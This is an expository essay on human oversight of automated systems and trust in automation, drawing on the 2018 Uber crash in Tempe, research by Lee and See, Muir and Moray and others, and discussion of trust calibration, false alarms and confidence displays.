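Uber's vehicle failed the tracking condition because its behaviour didn't change in response to the fact that mattered most. It is less clear whether it met the tracing condition, which requires one person to have an understanding that the engineers and the driver each had only in part. The engineers understood the suppression of braking but perhaps not how drivers behaved at night. The driver knew her duties but may not have known how badly the software handled jaywalkers.

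On this account, a machine can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, provided that it responds to the right reasons and somebody who understands it is accountable for it. Giving a person a button to intervene may add no such control. The test is hard to apply because people disagree about which reasons a vehicle should respond to, and the tracking condition doesn't specify how reliably it must respond to them.

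### What effective oversight requires

The four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* are closer to the operator's job. Epistemic access covers most of what it takes to notice and understand a problem, and self-control covers the ability to keep paying attention. Causal power covers authority, working controls and arguably time, because an operator with a working brake still can't prevent a collision 0.2 seconds away.

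The four conditions don't fully match the five premises. An overseer could meet all four conditions and still be a worse driver than the machine, unless skill counts as part of causal power. The five premises also leave out the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A supervisor whose bonus depends on uninterrupted service may see the danger, understand it and have a working button, but choose not to use it.

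*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* links the conditions for effective oversight to job design. Job design can't prevent someone with a conflicting interest from overseeing badly, but it can make the work more motivating, and people who find their contribution meaningful are more likely to have the right intentions. The Tempe driver's job was poorly designed by this standard, because she worked alone on a familiar loop and doing the job well looked the same as doing nothing.

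Ben Green doubts that lawmakers should rely on such conditions at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that score defendants or benefit claimants. He argues from empirical evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they can't reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad. He also objects that requiring oversight that doesn't work creates a false sense of security, and lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is open to the same objection.

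The evidence behind Green's first point doesn't apply directly to vehicles, because people who are watching the road are much better at seeing that a car is about to hit somebody than at judging whether a defendant's risk score is too high. His second point applies well. Uber treated the driver as its main protection in an emergency, and her presence made it easier to accept software that suppressed braking, a choice that a company could hardly have defended if it were testing the same software with nobody on board.

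Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but the evidence is expensive to gather. To show with 95% confidence that overseers miss fewer than 1% of dangerous events, a tester would need about 300 staged events without a miss. If the tester stages them every few minutes, the overseer will expect them and do unusually well. If the tester stages one per shift, the test takes 300 shifts. Many owners will find it cheaper to build a machine that needs the overseer less.

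### Improving the odds

An owner can make the premises more likely to hold by giving the person something relevant to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with 12 professional pilots. In one condition, a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. The pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task in this condition than when the computer did everything, and they tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand. In the 1996 experiment on adaptive allocation, returning the engine task to people for a while also improved their later monitoring. However, the activity has to keep the person's attention on the hazard. A quiz on a dashboard tablet would keep a safety driver awake but draw their eyes away from the road.

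Attention monitoring, in which a camera follows the person's eyes and software warns them when they look away, addresses the failure in Tempe more directly. The driver looked down 6 seconds before the impact. A warning after 3 seconds, followed by full braking 2.15 seconds later, would have slowed the vehicle to roughly 20 miles per hour by the time of impact. A warning after 2 seconds would have given her time to stop. But most of the benefit would probably have come from warnings earlier in the trip. Seven of her last 23 glances lasted at least 3 seconds, so she would have had several warnings before Herzberg stepped into the road, and a supervisor who received them could have ended the trip.

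After the crash, Uber added real-time monitoring and restored the second employee. The NTSB said these changes "begin" to address the problem. That seems about right, because a camera can show where a driver is looking, but a driver can look straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else.

Practice helps with speed and skill. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which is a large improvement compared with most of the other effects that Zhang and colleagues found, and they recommend training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert. Regular manual work would also slow the loss of skill. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Trainers can teach a general response, such as slowing down first and diagnosing later, but this works only for machines that are safer when slow.

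Earlier warnings give the driver more time to react but also cause more false alarms. If Uber's system had alerted the driver when it first detected something, 5.6 seconds before the impact, a driver with an average response time would have had almost 3 seconds to brake. But at that point the software had detected an object beside the car's path, as it must have done hundreds of times on every trip. A driver who received an alert for each one would soon ignore them. Designers can improve this trade-off with sensors that recognise hazards from further away, but they can't avoid it just by making the alarm more sensitive.

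A machine that can reach safety unaided doesn't depend on the chain of premises. Volvo had fitted the vehicle with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, less than the average takeover time. Its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, even if the driver did nothing. In the other three, the vehicle would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result, so the real odds of avoiding the collision were probably lower, but they would still have been far better than a distracted driver's.

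Uber also improved its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. But Uber had already studied this crash in detail, and it is easier to make software brake for a known case than for an unexpected one.

The Volvo system is more interesting than a better version of Uber's because a separate system can catch mistakes that the main one doesn't recognise. Uber and Volvo didn't run the two systems together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving, so it could have solved these engineering problems before putting a person alone in the car.

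## What trust in a machine is and how it forms

The safety driver in Tempe left Uber's software to monitor the road for seconds at a time. Her behaviour alone can't show whether she trusted the software, was bored, or had stopped thinking about it. Researchers therefore treat trust as a state of mind that influences but doesn't determine how people use a machine.

### Trust and its neighbours

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. A passenger who had nothing to lose from a taxi's mistakes would not need to trust it.

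Other definitions make trust an intention or a behaviour. The management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one step earlier in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They do so because workload, lack of time and many other things can affect whether an attitude leads to action, and a researcher who counts every use of a machine as trust will also count use by people who had no alternative.

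A machine's trustworthiness is how well it does what people trust it to do in given conditions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine, or of not acting because it raises no alert. An officer who distrusts an autopilot may still rely on it when she is alone on the bridge and has to study a chart. Another officer may trust the autopilot completely but steer by hand because switching it on would take longer than the manoeuvre.

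Compliance means acting on an alert. If a collision alarm never misses a ship but often sounds for waves, an officer can safely rely on its silence, but she will soon stop complying with its alerts. If the alarm instead misses many ships but is always right when it sounds, she should comply at once and keep looking out of the window the rest of the time. Asking her only whether she trusts the alarm would not reveal this difference.

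Self-confidence is a person's trust in their own ability to do the task without the machine. Somebody can trust an autopilot and still steer by hand because they think they steer better. They may be wrong about that. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, although the system copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

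### The objection that machines can only be reliable

Many philosophers would say that none of this is about trust. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, whereas relying on them can mean depending on their habits, fear or greed. After a poisoning scare, a customer who no longer trusts the local shop may still rely on it for food because there is nowhere else to buy it.

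The idea that trust is more than reliance is widely accepted, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Baier's best-known example of the difference is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. People who trust somebody, however, can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often drop the second half of that phrase and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal.

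If trust means depending on another's good will, nobody can trust an autopilot, because it has none. An officer who says she trusts it would mean that she expects it to work.

Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, and they call this a fundamental challenge for anyone who extends research on human relationships to machines. They respond that a machine embodies its designers' intentions because they gave it a purpose. They add that people react socially to technology and attribute motives to it, particularly when it talks.

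The second answer shows only that people treat machines as if they had good will. Baier could agree that people do this and still call it a mistake. The first answer is better because it identifies somebody who can have good will. If a taxi company hid a braking fault, its passengers could reasonably feel betrayed by the company, but not by the car.

Experiments suggest that the difference between people and machines affects behaviour as well as vocabulary. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and decide whether to hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller and others to what they thought was another operator, though the same controller did the work in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined. But how trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared affected their willingness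 to delegate to the supposed colleague and not to the controller. Trust predicted delegation to the machine more closely than delegation to the colleague.

Baier seems right about the ordinary meaning of "trust", at least where good will is important. The human factors definition is narrower. It describes an expectation of help under risk, which researchers can measure and which predicts what operators do. A designer can use this definition without settling the philosophical question. However, a high trust rating does not mean that the operator has the assurances a trusted colleague would provide, such as a duty to admit an error.

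### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose, categories that Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1992. These correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified as grounds for trusting a person.

| Basis | What the operator knows about the machine | Counterpart in a person | Example: collision-avoidance software |
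|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What it does and how reliably | Ability | It has avoided every ship for a month |
| Process | How it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Integrity: keeping to acceptable principles | It follows the collision regulations and shows its reasoning |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use is what they intended | Benevolence: wanting what is good for the other person | Its makers intended it for open water |

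The match is close for performance but looser for the others. Software that always applies the same rule is consistent, but it is never tempted to break the rule, and resisting that temptation is a large part of integrity in people.

The bases can support different conclusions. In the example, an officer entering a crowded harbour knows that the software has a good record, but also that its makers never intended it for harbours. Knowing its purpose should make her more careful even before it performs badly. Trust that rests on a single basis is also fragile. If the officer knows only the record, one near miss may destroy her trust. An officer who also understands how the software works can see that the near miss was caused by a failed camera, which a technician has since replaced.

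Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does between romantic partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. She and Moray found roughly the reverse, with faith important at the start. Lee and See suggest that the order depends on which information people get first, and that people are usually told what a machine is for before they see how it performs. Muir and Moray's result may not be robust, however. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, in 2021, as a failure. In that study, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and the student participants used automatic control more than the original participants had.

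### Three layers

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's paper and asked why trust varies between people and from one moment to the next. They distinguished three layers of trust, which *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) summarises.

Dispositional trust is the trust a person brings to any machine before using it, because of their personality, beliefs and background. Situational trust varies with the surroundings and the person's own state, such as workload or mood. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. An officer who likes technology may start a voyage with high trust in the collision-avoidance software, trust it less in fog, and permanently lose some trust in it after it turns towards a buoy in clear weather. She will probably judge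 that error more harshly than one in fog, since people lose more trust when automation fails at a task they find easy.

The layers matter for training because an employer can change learned trust much more easily than disposition. Disposition is also a poor guide to who will misuse a machine. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of general trust in automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence, but leave this for further research.

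### The experiments with simulated plants

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray report two experiments with a simulated industrial process that tested whether operators' ratings of trust predicted how they used automation. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and controlled the process by hand when they didn't. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, a finding relevant to complacency.

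Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation appeared. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to the component's other function, but not to an independent component in the same plant. People therefore judged components separately, which is sensible if the components are independent. An operator who sees a pump controller fail has no reason to suspect the heater unless the two share a sensor.

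Trust depended on how predictable a fault was as well as on its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can learn to compensate for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high, but not for one that is occasionally two degrees off in either direction.

Lee and Moray used a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, in which participants could run controllers automatically or by hand. In their first study, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials spread over three days. Trust changed with the plant's efficiency and with faults, but not immediately. After a fault, it stayed lower for several trials and recovered gradually.

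Trust alone did not explain when people switched to automatic control. Their self-confidence mattered too. When trust exceeded self-confidence, they tended to use the automation, and when self-confidence exceeded trust, they tended to work by hand. Ji Gao and Lee later turned this into an equation:

Preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

If an officer's trust in the autopilot is 70 out of 100 and her confidence in her own steering is 80, the difference is −10 and she will probably steer herself. If she is tired and her self-confidence falls to 60, the difference becomes +10 and she will probably switch the autopilot on, although her trust in it hasn't changed.

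The relationship was strong in the pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a model combining trust and self-confidence over time with each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three controllers. Because the model includes the biases, trust and self-confidence alone explain less than this. A further experiment showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation, which resemble Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer.

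People responded differently to their own failures than to the machine's. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) introduced disturbances that made the plant hard to control by hand. Very few participants switched to automatic control, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. When faults disabled the automation instead, participants did switch to manual. Subtracting self-confidence from trust can describe this pattern if participants' self-confidence stayed high while they were failing, but that leaves open why it stayed high.

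The idea also holds for more recent technology. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people judge whether two photographs showed the same face, first alone and then with advice from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. The more participants' trust in the system exceeded their self-confidence, the more they gained from its advice. But whether or not they said they trusted it, participants on average did worse than the system alone, because they rejected correct advice or missed the system's errors, although a few people reached 100%. Trusting the system was usually sensible because it was better at the task than most participants. With a system that was right 60% of the time, the most trusting participants would presumably have lost the most accuracy.

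### Which factors matter most

Each experiment on trust varies only a few of the possible influences, so separate experiments can't show which are largest. In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the available studies of trust in robots. They found that the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, were most strongly associated with trust. The environment was moderately associated with it, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics were.

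That ranking agrees with Muir and Moray's finding about competence, but it probably understates the importance of the person. Experimenters can change how well a robot performs between sessions, but they can't change a participant's upbringing, and factors that they can vary widely tend to show larger effects. A later meta-analysis of trust in AI by Alexandra Kaplan, Hancock and others found that characteristics of the person predicted trust, along with those of the AI and the context. It still makes sense for designers to begin with performance, since that is the factor they control.

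### Trust as a process

The slow recovery in the pasteurisation plant suggests that people revise trust a little at a time. A simple equation can represent this:

New trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 100 when the machine succeeds and 0 when it fails. After each trial, trust moves toward the outcome by a share of the gap between them, called the rate. Suppose an operator begins with trust of 50, and the rate is 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, so that failures count for more.

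| Trial | Outcome | Calculation | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 50 + 0.1 × 50 | 55.0 |
| 2 | Success | 55 + 0.1 × 45 | 59.5 |
| 3 | Success | 59.5 + 0.1 × 40.5 | 63.6 |
| 4 | Failure | 63.6 − 0.3 × 63.6 | 44.5 |
| 5 | Success | 44.5 + 0.1 × 55.5 | 50.0 |
| 6 | Success | 50 + 0.1 × 50 | 55.0 |
| 7 | Success | 55 + 0.1 × 45 | 59.5 |
| 8 | Success | 59.5 + 0.1 × 40.5 | 63.6 |

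One failure cancels the trust gained from about four successes. Trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time would average 75 in the long run, because at that level the gains from nine successes balance the loss from one failure. If trust rose and fell at equal rates, the average would be 90.

The table assumes that the operator keeps using the machine. If her self-confidence is 50, she will switch to manual control after trial 4, when her trust falls to 44.5. She then sees none of the later successes, and her trust stays where it is. Lee and See point out that operators can't observe an automatic pump controller they have switched off, so they get no evidence that could restore their trust in it. A colleague with the same experience and a self-confidence of 40 would keep using the machine, and her trust would recover within four trials. Small differences between people can therefore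 lead to opposite habits. An operator who ignores an automatic warning, by contrast, can still see whether it was right.

Real trust is less regular than this. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) describes it as vague and quick to change when a driver first uses a new system, and more stable with experience, so the rate of change ought to fall over time. Lee and See also report that early unreliability does lasting damage to trust, and that trust drops steeply below a certain level of reliability. Studies put that level anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on the system, so designers have no single figure for how reliable a system must be.

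Lee and Moray's own, more detailed equation combined trust in the previous trial with the plant's performance and faults in the current and previous trials, plus random variation. It weighted failures separately from successes only by treating faults as separate events. A rise and a fall in performance of the same size had equal and opposite effects on trust.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, removed that restriction with a switched linear model. "Linear" means that the next value of trust is a weighted sum:

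Next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

A "switched" model uses one set of values for A, B and G when performance is below a threshold and another when it is above. The simple equation works the same way, with A equal to 0.7 after a failure and 0.9 after a success. Williams and colleagues added four modes that apply only when trust is near 0% or 100%, to keep it within that range.

Williams and colleagues tested the model with 51 people who supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. Participants could spread the formation out to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they did subtractions when they had time to spare. Participants reported changes in trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused after 45 seconds without a report. Performance was the recent rate of finding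 survivors minus a benchmark calculated from the average rate since the start. The researchers fitted the model to each participant's first full session and used the second to test its predictions.

They then sorted the participants into three groups by A, the share of their current trust that carried over to the next step. The last two columns of the table show 1 − A, the share that faded at each step.

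| Group | Share of participants | Faded per step, poor performance | Faded per step, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The pessimists lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, as the common saying goes, and the optimists did the reverse. Most people were in neither group. The ambivalent group's trust was uneven in a different way, moving almost three times as much for a given change in performance when performance was poor. A model that used the same values for everyone would have hidden these differences.

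The percentages make the groups look better established than they are. They correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49 rather than 51, and four people are too few to establish a type. The fitted value of B for the pessimists is also negative, which would mean that their trust fell slightly when the robots found survivors faster. The model may therefore have fitted noise as well as the pessimists' caution.

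Williams and colleagues found that each group's model had a smaller maximum prediction error than a single model of the whole population. For the pessimists and optimists, the maximum error was even smaller than with models fitted to individuals, which they attribute to the individual models fitting quirks of the first session. This is plausible, but if they tested each group's model only on its own members, the comparison favours small groups, because the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among fifty. The study does support letting the rates differ between success and failure, and between people. A larger sample would be needed to show how many types of people there are.

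### Measuring trust

All these models need a measure of trust, which usually comes from a questionnaire. The most widely used is a 12-item scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Critics have asked whether distrust is the opposite of trust, as a single total score implies, or a separate attitude. The five items about distrust come first, and Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues reported in 2019 that this order may bias the answers towards trust. People also rate whether the system behaves in an underhanded way, which makes little sense for a pump controller unless they are judging its makers.

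Newer scales are designed to separate more aspects of trust, but people may not distinguish them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, and they had difficulty telling the three apart. A questionnaire that covers both trust and trustworthiness may therefore measure the same impression twice, although the distinction is sound in theory. A general rating at the end of a session also misses changes in trust during the session. Asking more often captures those changes but interrupts the work, as the pauses in Williams and colleagues' simulation did.

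Researchers can infer trust from whether people switch the automation on, how long they leave it on, how often they overrule it and where they look. This doesn't interrupt the operators, and it measures the behaviour that affects safety. But behaviour also depends on workload, self-confidence and employers' instructions. For example, operators who are forbidden to take manual control will appear to trust the machine completely, whether or not they do.

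Comparing people's behaviour with their questionnaire answers is more informative than using either alone. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes each and gave them a trust questionnaire. The signallers worked in clearly different ways even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Those who intervened more reported different levels of trust from those who intervened less, but only on some dimensions. This is one of relatively few studies of people who use automation in their jobs and have had much more than a few days to form an opinion of it.

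With physiological measures, researchers hope to track trust continuously without asking questions. They record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG), sweating through the skin's electrical conductance, or the heartbeat. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (2025), participants oversaw a simulated robot arm that was supposedly loading equipment on the International Space Station, while a headset recorded their brain activity. All of these signals also change for reasons other than trust. The skin conductance of a ship's officer may rise because she distrusts the autopilot, because a ferry is close or because the bridge is hot. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that interpreting such signals depends heavily on the task, so researchers need either laborious annotation or tightly controlled conditions. A model trained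 to recognise distrust in the simulated loading task would have to be retrained for use on a ship.

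## Matching trust to what the machine can do

Judging whether an operator trusts a machine too much or too little requires measuring the machine's performance as well as the operator's trust. If a ship's officer rates her trust in a collision-avoidance program at 70 out of 100, that rating is too high if the program avoids other ships only half the time, and too low if it fails only once in a thousand encounters.

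### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot a person's trust against the machine's capability. Calibration is the correspondence between the two. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below (distrust).

A person can also judge a machine correctly overall but misjudge particular aspects of it. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one program handles 99% of encounters and another handles 70%, and the officer rates them 80 and 75, her resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, she trusts the program more to detect steel ships than to detect small wooden boats. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when fog covers the cameras and rises again when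 it clears.

These terms describe attitudes. Parasuraman and Riley introduced two more terms for behaviour, misuse and disuse, in *Humans and automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the people who remain, as happens under the leftover rule. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

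Kraus treats the absence of misuse and disuse as a sign that trust is calibrated. This sign is unreliable because a heavy workload can make an officer rely on a program she rightly distrusts. Her trust is already calibrated, but a second officer would help by sharing the work.

### A gap between two numbers

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a chatbot that checks a user's calibration during the conversation. It repeatedly calculates:

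Gap = human trust estimate − machine trustworthiness estimate

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If the user's estimate exceeds the machine's by more than a threshold, the program records over-trust and warns the user to verify the output. If it falls short by more than the threshold, the program records under-trust and displays encouragement. The threshold is 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks. A user with an estimate of 0.80, working with a machine at 0.73, would therefore be over-trusting in a legal task but well calibrated in a hiring task.

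The formula assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same thing in the machine's estimate as in the human's, and that each estimate measures what it is meant to measure. The test with 15 people gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. The machine's estimate started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. The participants' estimates came from a questionnaire and started at 0.658 on average. All 15 therefore counted as under-trusting before they had used the chatbot. After that, the machine's estimate changed only when a researcher, working behind the scenes, recorded a fault or an improvement and judged how much it mattered. About 85% of the weight in the human estimate came from whether the participant accepted each answer, so it measured reliance more than trust.

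Anyone using a fixed threshold also assumes that a gap of a given size is equally likely to signal trouble in every kind of task. Ding and colleagues chose the strictest threshold for legal tasks because the stakes seemed highest there. But the gaps in legal tasks were smaller, so the program called for action in only 64% of steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance. The warnings also had little effect. When a warning appeared alone during over-trust, the human estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

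Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust in which the researcher tried it. It did so by raising the machine's estimate, and in half the cases the human estimate rose too. Improving a machine until it deserves the trust it gets is a good remedy, and often the best one. Here, however, the researcher who issued the correction also recorded it as evidence of trustworthiness, so the gap was almost certain to narrow. Ding and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their main conclusion is that readers can tell from the gap that the two estimates disagree, but not which is wrong, and they want the next version to keep the evidence behind each.

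### Why a correct average is not enough

There can be a serious problem even when the estimates are perfect and the gap is zero. Suppose a program classifies radar echoes, and the officer can either accept its answer or work out her own. Of every 100 echoes, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The program correctly classifies 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 88% overall. The officer correctly classifies 80% of each kind.

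| What the officer does | Easy echoes right | Hard echoes right | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on the program | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Relies on it at random, 88% of the time | 74.6 | 12.5 | 87 |
| Always relies on it | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Relies on it only for easy echoes | 76 | 16 | 92 |

An officer who trusts the program at 88 out of 100 has an average gap of zero, but her trust is 7 points too low for easy echoes and 28 points too high for hard ones. If she acts on that trust by accepting a random 88% of the answers, she does slightly worse than if she accepted them all. To reach 92, she needs specificity, which means recognising the hard echoes and working those out herself.

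She also has to be fairly good at recognising them. If she sorts a share q of both kinds correctly, she gets 76 + 16q echoes right. That is about 90 when q is 90%, but 88 when q is 75%, the same as accepting everything. Below 75%, she gets fewer right by being selective than by accepting everything. Being selective also can't help if the echoes that are hard for the program are equally hard for her, because with 60% accuracy on those she gains nothing by taking over. A remedy that makes people more selective is therefore useful only if they can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong and have knowledge that it lacks.

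### Alarms that are mostly false

An alarm can deserve much more trust when it is silent than when it sounds. Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of cases, and the alarm sounds in 95% of the cases with a hazard (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of those without one (its specificity in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to Lee and See's). In 10,000 cases, 100 have a hazard, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 safe cases, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are true. Of the 9,410 cases in which it stays silent, only 5 contain a hazard.

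The share of true alarms is so low because safe cases outnumber hazards by 99 to 1. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which often arise because designers set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the hazard is.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* treats compliance and reliance as separate responses to a warning system. An earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that they might be two dimensions of trust. In the example, an officer can rely on the alarm's silence almost completely, but whether she should comply when it sounds depends on what she would have to do. Looking out of the window for a minute each time takes about six minutes for each real hazard she finds, which is worthwhile if the hazard is a collision, but stopping the engines each time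 may not be.

After many false alarms, people comply less with an alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes this as a drawback that designers don't always recognise. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people in their experiment answered roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true. An officer who did this would answer 16% of the alarms and catch about 15 of the 100 hazards, although the alarm detects 95.

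Designers can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less ready to sound, but then it will miss more hazards. With illustrative figures for a stricter setting, the exchange looks like this:

| In 10,000 cases | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 45% |
| Chance of a hazard when the alarm is silent | 1 in 1,882 | 1 in 491 |

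The stricter setting deserves more compliance and less reliance.

The cry-wolf effect isn't inevitable. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres in 2009 and found that 45% were false. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can check alerts against the traffic they see for themselves, but somebody in a windowless engine room may have no similar way to tell true alerts from false ones.

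### Showing confidence and giving reasons

A machine could help users recognise the hard cases by displaying how likely each answer is to be right. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who used a decision aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others also saw its confidence change during the flight. Those who saw the changing display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their response after wrong advice. This is what we would expect from the radar example, since the overall figure doesn't help users tell which cases are hard.

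Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy got a less encouraging result in 2020, when they asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. Seeing a confidence score helped participants calibrate their trust in the model but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that participants may not have known enough to make up for the model's errors. An instructor pilot, by contrast, can feel the aircraft shudder, which a decision aid might not detect.

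Explanations can help people judge when to trust an AI system only if they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. A fluent explanation can persuade users without giving them any way to check it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Making people think before they accept a machine's answer may work better than explaining the answer to them. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by having users commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. These designs reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective ones least. Such a procedure suits a doctor with a minute to spare but is useless to a safety driver who has to brake immediately.

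### Telling people about the limits

Manufacturers often warn users about a system's weaknesses in advance, partly because it is cheap. Ventura and colleagues tested such warnings in their study of skin lesions by giving each participant one of five introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group also saw an example of each, along with a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Participants then saw 15 cases, each with a score for melanoma (a skin cancer), a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

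The participants who had learned about the weakness trusted the predictions more, by about 6 points out of 100, than those who had seen no examples. The demonstration of the weakness may have had no effect of its own, because this group had also seen examples, and its ratings did not differ reliably from those of participants who had seen one of each without the demonstration. If it did have an effect, one possible reason is that disclosing a limitation makes a system seem more honest or better understood. Differences in trust in the system as a whole disappeared once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust AI and a few other characteristics.

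On average, the set of cases participants saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in the predictions was from the system's measured performance, and the introduction accounted for another 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as evidence that people notice the quality of what they experience, but part of the effect comes from how the gap is measured. If everyone had answered 70 regardless of what they saw, people shown cases with accurate predictions would still have been at a different distance from the system's measured performance than people shown cases with poor ones.

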